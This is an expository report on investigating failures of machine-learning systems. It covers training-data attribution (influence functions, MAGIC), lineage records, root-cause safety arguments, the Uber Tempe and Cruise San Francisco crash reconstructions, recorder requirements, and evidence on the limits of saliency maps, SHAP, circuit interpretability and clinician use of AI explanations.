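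A tiny model shows the calculation. Its only parameter is θ, which it predicts for every case, and its loss is ½(θ − *y*)². If 100 training values average 4, training sets θ to 4. Suppose one of them is a suspicious 9 and the test value is 2. The gradients are 4 − 9 = −5 for the training value and 4 − 2 = 2 for the test value, and *H* is 1. The influence is −(2 × −5) = 10, so removing the 9 should change the test loss by −10/100 = −0.1. Retraining without the 9 moves θ to 3.949 and changes the loss by −0.0997.

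The estimate is this good because the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images.

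Part of the trouble on ImageNet was that the effect of removing a single photograph is hard to measure. When Basu and colleagues trained their network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) finds that on neural networks the influence formula approximates a different quantity, roughly how the trained network would change if it had to unlearn an example while staying close to its current behaviour. This can still help engineers find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't tell an investigator what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data. The influence scores in the ventilator study came from a convolutional network,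 so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of networks trained with and without the disputed patients.

### Stronger methods since 2025

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence of the training data exactly, by working backwards through every step of the training run. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because of random starting values and the random order of the examples, and no method can attribute that difference to the data. *MAGIC* therefore holds all the randomness fixed and addresses only how this particular network would have turned out with different data.

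To test MAGIC, researchers repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training images, retrained a small image classifier, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because MAGIC uses a linear approximation around the original training set.

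The main drawback is that each decision under investigation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the computation by studying many decisions together, but loses much of the accuracy. In the paper's test on images, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.91, while the new method, with 100 backward passes for 500 decisions, reached 0.45. An accident investigation concerns only one decision or a handful, so MAGIC is the better choice if the manufacturer has enough computing power. Researchers have also begun to use MAGIC on robots. *GUILD* (2026) applies it to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance.

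If engineers already suspect a group of training examples, they can retrain without it, which is more direct than MAGIC and takes less computation. MAGIC is more useful when they don't know which examples to suspect, because one calculation scores every training example. In the umbrella case, it might put a few hundred street scenes at the top of the list. Someone would still have to notice that each contains an unlabelled, half-hidden person, and then find the instruction that told the labellers to skip them. If the training set had contained no half-hidden people at all, there would be no examples responsible for the error to find. Grouping the failures, as HUDD does, would be more likely to expose such a gap.

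### What the lineage record must hold

These experiments are possible only if the manufacturer has kept enough information to repeat the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom need the starting parameters, the order in which the network saw the examples, and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. The data and the final weights are not enough. For the whole tracing procedure, a lineage record should hold at least the following:

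| Task | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the decision | The exact model version in the product, the code that prepares its inputs, and the versions of the software libraries |
| Examine the data | Every example and label, the labelling instructions and their earlier versions, and a list of what the team discarded and why |
| Repeat the training | Starting parameters, random seeds, order of the examples, optimiser settings and saved intermediate states |
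| Judge the repair | The test data, how the team has already used it, and the results of failed versions as well as successful ones |

The conclusion can depend on the random seeds used in training. Suppose engineers correct the labels, retrain the detector, and see the score for the person under the umbrella rise from 0.2 to 0.6. If retraining several times on the old labels with different seeds gives scores from 0.1 to 0.7, the rise does not show that the old labels caused the low score. The engineers should either keep the randomness fixed or train several networks on each set of labels and compare the average scores.

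### When a factor goes along with failure

A team can look for factors associated with poor results across thousands of training runs, rather than investigate a single decision. *Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study from the University of Göttingen, does this for decision trees. The researchers trained trees on 270 datasets with 300 combinations of settings, for a total of 81,000 runs. They then fitted an explainable boosting machine, a readable model, to predict a run's accuracy from its settings and the properties of its data. The model explained 90% of the variation in accuracy, and its predictions were off by 0.03 on average. Severe imbalance between the classes was one of the main factors behind poor results, and the settings mattered less.

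This close fit shows only that the model predicts well, although according to the abstract it guarantees that the model has found what really determines performance. The pneumonia model also described its records correctly, but the link it found between asthma and lower risk did not mean that asthma protected patients.

The study's design supports some causal conclusions better than others. The researchers chose the settings themselves and combined them with every dataset, so a setting that lowers accuracy on average probably causes the drop. But they did not choose how unbalanced each dataset was, and unbalanced datasets may also tend to have fewer examples of the rare class or less reliable labels, either of which could be the real cause. There are also only 270 datasets to compare, however many runs each one provides.

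The researchers checked the explanations by judging whether the listed factors made sense for five successful and five unsuccessful runs. A stronger check would be to rebalance the data from an unsuccessful run, change nothing else, and see whether the accuracy rises by the predicted amount. Until someone does that, the study gives engineers good candidate causes to investigate.

### Arguing that the cause has gone

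*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template, the root-cause argument, for using the work of tracing and repairing a failure in a safety case. The developer lists the observed failures, sets out competing hypotheses about their cause, and tests these with audits, counterfactuals and ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time). The argument ends with the claims that the developer has deployed a mitigation and that it removes the hazard.

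The reasoning is abductive, going from the observations to the explanation that best fits them. Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning depends on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias. The requirement to list rival hypotheses is a sensible protection because it makes the developer consider what else could have caused the same failures.

Their own example shows how easily the last step can go wrong. An AI system keeps crashing after long use, and the engineers suspect a memory leak, corrupted user data or overheating. They update the memory-management module, the crashes stop, and they regard the leak as confirmed. But installing the update probably meant restarting the system, which may have cleared the corrupted data. The new module may also do less work and so keep the processor cooler. The crashes would stop, at least for a while, under any of the three hypotheses, so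 the engineers can't tell from this result which one is correct.

The engineers need a test whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. If a memory leak caused the crashes, memory use should climb steadily before each crash in the old version and stay level in the new one. Reinstalling the old module on a test machine should also bring the crashes back, even with clean data and good cooling. The engineers also have to wait long enough to tell whether the crashes have stopped. If the system used to crash at random about once every 100 hours, it has a 5% chance of running for 300 hours without a crash even if the update did nothing.

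The same approach works for the umbrella case. If the labelling instruction was the root cause, the engineers should see roughly this pattern:

| Change before retraining | People under umbrellas | People half hidden by parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a new random seed | Missed | Missed |
| Umbrella pictures added | Found | Missed |
| Existing images relabelled under a new instruction | Found | Found |
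| Old labels restored | Missed | Missed |

The right-hand column is the most informative because an umbrella prompted the repair and nobody added pictures of people behind cars. If relabelling helps with umbrellas but not with parked cars, the instruction was at most part of the cause. Without the top row, it would be easy to credit the diagnosis with an improvement that almost any retraining would have produced, as it is with HUDD's results.

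Before running these tests, the engineers must also relabel the test images, in case their labels followed the old instruction. They should use pictures that were not used in the diagnosis. By the 3/*n* rule, if the detector has no misses in 300 new pictures of half-hidden people, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. They also have to repeat the general tests, since retraining can damage something that used to work. In two of Fahmy and colleagues' comparisons, retraining the gaze network without HUDD's groups made it slightly less accurate than before.

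The template's opening words have the developer justify the safety of the whole system by explaining and eliminating an observed risk. Even all this evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The tests support only a narrower goal, that the labelling instruction no longer causes the car to miss half-hidden people. The detector may have other insufficiencies that no input has triggered yet, and the safety case needs separate evidence about those.

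## What have accident investigations learned from decision records?

Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes of automated cars from logs of the cars' intermediate results. In both cases, the logs showed which part of the system went wrong and when, but gave few clues to why the learned parts produced their results.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*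 (2019).

Uber's system worked in stages. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", predicted the object's path, and planned the car's motion. The log kept the result of each stage:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
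| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
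| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The car detected the woman in plenty of time but did not predict that she would cross its lane until 1.2 seconds before impact. Two design rules explain the delay. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known motion. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after tracking them steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

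The one-second wait was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system used that second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

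Because these rules are explicit, anyone can estimate what would have happened without the wait. The system also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At the recorded speeds, a car that began braking immediately within this limit would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the wait and raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. Together, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The system's failure to predict her path in the four seconds before the wait contributed more to her death than the wait did.

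The forward-facing video alone would have been misleading. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's logs recorded no interaction.

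### Causes outside the driving log

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

Most of this could not have come from the driving log. Investigators learned from company records and interviews that Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of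 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to simulate them. Yet the software's design did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Requirements traceability is meant to reveal this kind of gap in the specification.

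After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and considered that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is encouraging, but the simulation replays the crash that prompted the changes, so it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

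Nobody explained why the software had classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. The NTSB treated misclassification as a limitation that developers should expect and guard against. It was reasonable not to look for a deeper cause, because a car that keeps a record of an object's past positions can often predict the object's path even when the label is wrong.

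### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent had analysed the technical causes. Much of Exponent's analysis is blacked out, and Stanford CIS (2024), Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both reports:

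| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan suggest that they may collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
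| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, but the system registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The system detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

Exponent explains why the taxi moved again. The collision detector calculated the point of impact from the positions of objects tracked just beforehand. The relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the system wrongly placed her beside the car. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after this kind of frontal impact, but only to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for that lane's edge, so the system did not classify its position as a proper stopping place and drove on.

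The log also helped to rule out unstable classification, which was a plausible cause of the dragging given what happened in Tempe. In the last two seconds before impact, the system repeatedly lost and regained its classification of the woman as a pedestrian. But the collision rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would not have changed the response.

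Exponent is less convincing about the first impact. It concludes that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Yet by its own calculation, a command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Koopman concludes that the taxi had enough time to stop.

Koopman also looks further back for causes. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left less time to respond to a surprise and may have broken California's traffic law. The planning software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the taxi's path, but did not account for what would happen if they hit each other.

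The taxi also did not wait for human advice after the impact. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced this design. Exponent's assignment excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture, so its search for causes did not extend to them. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for insufficiencies in the design.

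The choice of cause also affects the remedy. According to NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still. That recall addressed the dragging but not the taxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might end up back in its lane.

### Why investigators could trace these crashes

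Both cars had separate modules for perceiving objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Each module passed results with recognisable names to the next, and the car stored them. Exponent's engineers went through Cruise's data frame by frame, using a program that displays what the car perceived, predicted and planned. They could therefore find the first wrong result without understanding every calculation that produced it.

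Investigators could explain the rules that people had written, such as those to discard an object's history, to wait one second, or to pull over after a side impact. They could also find a wrong label in a map. But Cruise's prediction model was a deep neural network, and the log contained its predicted paths without the reasons for them. This may bias the list of causes towards readable components, because when a learned model and a written rule both contribute to a crash, investigators are more likely to explain the rule.

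Dividing the system into modules also helped to cause the crashes. In Tempe, the prediction module lost the woman's earlier positions whenever the system reclassified her. In San Francisco, the collision detector relied on a position that the tracking software had got wrong. A single network that maps camera images directly to steering and braking doesn't pass data between modules, and could in principle use everything in the images. It might have avoided Uber's mistake, but if it had made a different one, investigators would have had a much smaller record to examine.

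If the Tempe car had used a single network, the log would have contained the camera images and the commands to steer and brake, and investigators could also have obtained the network's weights. The log would have shown that the car hardly slowed down, but not why. The network might have failed to detect the woman, expected her to stay in the next lane, or recognised the danger but learned to hesitate, and each fault would need a different repair.

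Investigators could still edit the images, as in the umbrella case, and might find that the network brakes when they remove the bicycle or add a crosswalk under the woman's feet. But a learned delay in braking would be especially hard to trace to its origin in training. Uber's engineers had given their one-second wait a name, a duration and a purpose, whereas a network could learn a similar delay from examples of human driving without anyone intending it.

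### What recorders need to keep

Ordinary vehicle recorders cannot replace these logs. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Their measurements of the car's motion agreed with Uber's log where the two overlapped, which is a useful check because Uber supplied the log. But the modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman. Their recordings might also have been too short for the San Francisco crash, in which 16.7 seconds passed between the pedestrian entering the crosswalk and the taxi's final stop.

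A complete record also has to reach the people who need it. About three minutes after the San Francisco crash, the taxi sent Cruise's remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise initially classified the crash as minor. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but staff did not mention it when they briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They instead tried to play a full 45-second video over a poor internet connection. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

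An aircraft's flight data recorder typically keeps about 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. These can show that a pilot pushed the nose down, and the separate cockpit voice recorder may reveal why, because pilots talk to each other. If a neural network controlled the aircraft, investigators would have the same kinds of measurements but no conversation to help explain its actions.

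In 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as guidance for developers. Under objectives EXP-08 and EXP-09, the recorded data must allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs. This is a sound minimum because it lets them replay the incident. If they also have the exact model version and the network always gives the same output for the same input, they can recalculate all its internal values later, so the recorder doesn't need to store them. A network whose output also depends on earlier images is harder to replay, because investigators would need its saved internal state or all the inputs that shaped it, which may go back well before the incident.

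Replaying an incident does not by itself reveal a cause inside the model. Investigators can narrow the search further if the recorder stores the results that pass between the system's components, as well as the whole system's inputs and outputs. Suppose that a visual landing guidance system, one of the concept paper's examples, uses a network to find the corners of the runway in a camera image and conventional code to calculate the aircraft's position from them. The image and final position are enough for investigators to know that something went wrong, but they also need the recorded corners to tell quickly whether the network or the calculation was at fault. If the network mistook a taxiway for the runway, they still won't know why. In Tempe, a record of only the whole system's inputs and outputs would have left out the changing classifications and predicted paths.

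EASA has since published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to more autonomous systems. It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described its approach to a conference of aviation authorities in September. Recording length matters more with reinforcement learning, because a controller trained this way may accept a small disadvantage now for a larger benefit later. If that choice leads to an accident several minutes afterwards, a recording of only the last few seconds will not include it.

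## Can an explanation of an opaque model count as evidence?

Replaying an incident does not show why a neural network made its decision, so many developers use post-hoc explanations, and some want to cite them in safety cases. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 papers, lists explainability as one of the six main pillars of certification. But a post-hoc explanation may not accurately describe how the network reached its decision, and even an accurate one is useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from it.

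### How the common methods work

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel matters to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the network's score for a class such as "pedestrian". A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Such maps tend to be noisy, so researchers have devised variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the image with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and discards negative values. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, so its map shows regions rather than single pixels.

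LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. For a pedestrian detector, LIME might hide different patches of the image and find that the score drops most when it hides the legs. LIME needs no access to the network's internals.

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts from the average prediction over a baseline, usually the training data, then adds the actual inputs one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

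Suppose that a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from two yes-or-no inputs. It predicts 2% for patients with neither fever nor low oxygen, 6% for fever alone, 12% for low oxygen alone, and 40% for both. In the baseline, half the patients have a fever and half have low oxygen, independently of each other. The average prediction is then 15% for all patients, 23% for those with a fever and 26% for those with low oxygen. For a patient with both, the calculation is:

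| Order | Fever adds | Low oxygen adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first (15 → 23 → 40) | 8 | 17 |
| Low oxygen first (15 → 26 → 40) | 14 | 11 |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | 11 | 14 |

The two values add up to 25 percentage points, the difference between this patient's 40% and the average of 15%. They don't show that most of the risk comes from having both problems at once. They also depend on the baseline. If it contained only patients with neither problem, the values for the same model would be 16 and 22.

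### Justifications and introspective explanations

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calculates how many of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply when nobody can read the software. Even with a complete specification, only 26% of the verification methods would remain, compared with 97% of the testing methods, counting highly recommended methods double. Engineers could no longer use inspections and walkthroughs, in which people read the implementation to look for bad logic. Explanations might restore some of these methods if they could make a network readable.

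Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two kinds of verbal explanation. An introspective explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, while a justification is a learned description of how a person might defend the same prediction. Justifications may be easier for non-specialists to understand, but they hold that justifications cannot be a basis for assurance because they don't reflect the model's internal process. The driving models whose written reasons barely affected the steering are a clear example.

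The same principle should apply to heat maps and SHAP values, since they serve the same purpose in a safety case. It is harder to apply to them because every summary of a large network leaves something out, so it can be faithful only to a degree. In either case, an expert's opinion that an explanation makes sense is poor evidence that it is introspective, because a good justification would also make sense.

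### Maps of a network that has forgotten everything

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change completely.

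The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed practically the same. With Integrated Gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost almost all resemblance to the original, and a person looking at the picture could easily miss this.

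In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Adebayo and colleagues find that such maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network or training data. The outlines usually match the object that a viewer expects the network to use, so the map appears to confirm that expectation. A developer might therefore cite such a map to show that a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians, when an untrained detector might have produced the same map.

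Later work qualifies these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test on images constructed to contain several objects. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, respond to random weights. Developers should therefore run the test on their own network and images instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

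Passing both tests is also weak evidence in a method's favor. A method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless speckles would pass, because different weights would give different speckles.

### What SHAP values cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the values it gives the inputs for one case add up to the difference between that case's prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the value it would have had alone.

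A model with one input shows how completeness can make SHAP values misleading. The input's SHAP value must equal the model's prediction minus its average prediction. Suppose a model predicts risk from oxygen level alone, and one patient's predicted risk is 15%, which is also the average. The SHAP value for oxygen is then zero, yet a slight fall in oxygen might raise the predicted risk to 60%. A doctor could wrongly take the zero to mean that oxygen makes no difference to the prediction.

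The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether its output changes when one input changes a little. Suppose that someone answers by applying a fixed rule to the SHAP values. The rule's sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" that it guarantees for every model whose output does change. Its specificity is the chance of a correct "no" that it guarantees for every model whose output doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

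specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule with 90% sensitivity therefore has at most 10% specificity, so it does no better than ignoring the model and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

The result holds under these conditions:

- The user relies only on the values from a complete and linear method.
- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes something outside the range in question. One training example is enough.
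- The possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case, then adjusts them far away from it until their SHAP values match. Networks trained on real data might never resemble these constructions, so the theorem does not rule out that SHAP works well in practice.

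Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to test whether explanation methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was rather severe because it used single pixels, while people usually read a heat map by region.

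All these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for a very small change in one input. Larger changes are better tested directly, by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a network responds to a 5% change in ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the network's output can change. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could check a whole photograph this way.

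This matters for the ventilator study, which relied partly on near-zero scores for inputs such as age. The theorem doesn't directly address those scores, which were averages over many patients. But the researchers could have changed each patient's recorded age and counted how many predictions changed. That would have given better evidence with little extra work.

### When several mechanisms fit

A more ambitious kind of explanation identifies the mechanism inside the network. Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour, and work out what each piece does. An investigator would want a single correct answer, because rival mechanisms may require different repairs.

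Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking for "first only" and "second only" and combining the answers. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In slightly larger networks, the median number of explanations rose to 910,000. That number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, but no network trained on a single task had only one circuit with one interpretation.

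*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason this happens. If two parallel pathways can each produce the behaviour, a circuit that contains either one passes the usual test.

These were toy networks, and the results might differ for larger ones. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on two-step questions, including one about the villain of *The Lion King*. He selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. The model then often gave the intermediate answer, for example "Simba" instead of "Scar". Random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same in 3 of 10 questions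 for the first model, 7 of 10 for the second and 7 of 8 for the third.

Another of his experiments shows how evidence that looks causal can mislead. In a task about capital cities, switching off 12 neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. Most researchers would take this as proof that the 12 neurons mattered to the answer, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any question, and Yavuz found no sign that they held information about a particular city.

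The choice of analysis can also change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used thousands of combinations of settings from published software to search for the circuit behind one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers perform the task and how widely the work is spread. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a statement, two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

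Much of this disagreement arose because the settings produced circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they included, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some real information, but not enough for a company to file one analysis as *the* explanation. Mahale proposes that companies declare every defensible way to run the analysis and report how many agree. His most lenient standard requires 80% agreement, but the most common statement in this study reached 41.1%. The study covers one old model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but the procedure would work for any of them.

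Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets engineers predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for a repair, which engineers can test directly, but less satisfactory for a claim that the network will behave well on new inputs, because two mechanisms that agree on every test input may differ on others.

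According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the evidence identifies a class of explanations but doesn't show which one is true. A careful safety case could claim only what all the explanations in that class share. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz checked four different sets of four neurons in one model, and all four sets contained the same two neurons. A claim about those two neurons would be safer than a claim about any one set.

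### Do people notice the warning?

Even a faithful explanation can fail to help the person who has to act on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested this with a fully transparent model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help, ten in a training phase and twelve in a test. Some could see how the model arrived at its price, while others saw only the price. Seeing the workings did not help people catch the model's mistakes. Those participants saw the model itself rather than a possibly unfaithful explanation of it, so a white-box model doesn't solve this problem either.

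Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger test with clinicians in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, judging whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

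Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from the normal model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain is little evidence of what the explanations contributed, because the baseline involved no AI.

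The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer looking for faults would probably have recognised this as a warning, but clinicians working through a case may not have realised that a highlight in the wrong place was a reason to ignore the prediction.

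Other studies have found little benefit from adding explanations to a useful model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment it describes, 118 people who were not medical experts found counterfactual explanations easier to understand than LIME's and trusted them more, but greater trust helps only when the model is right.

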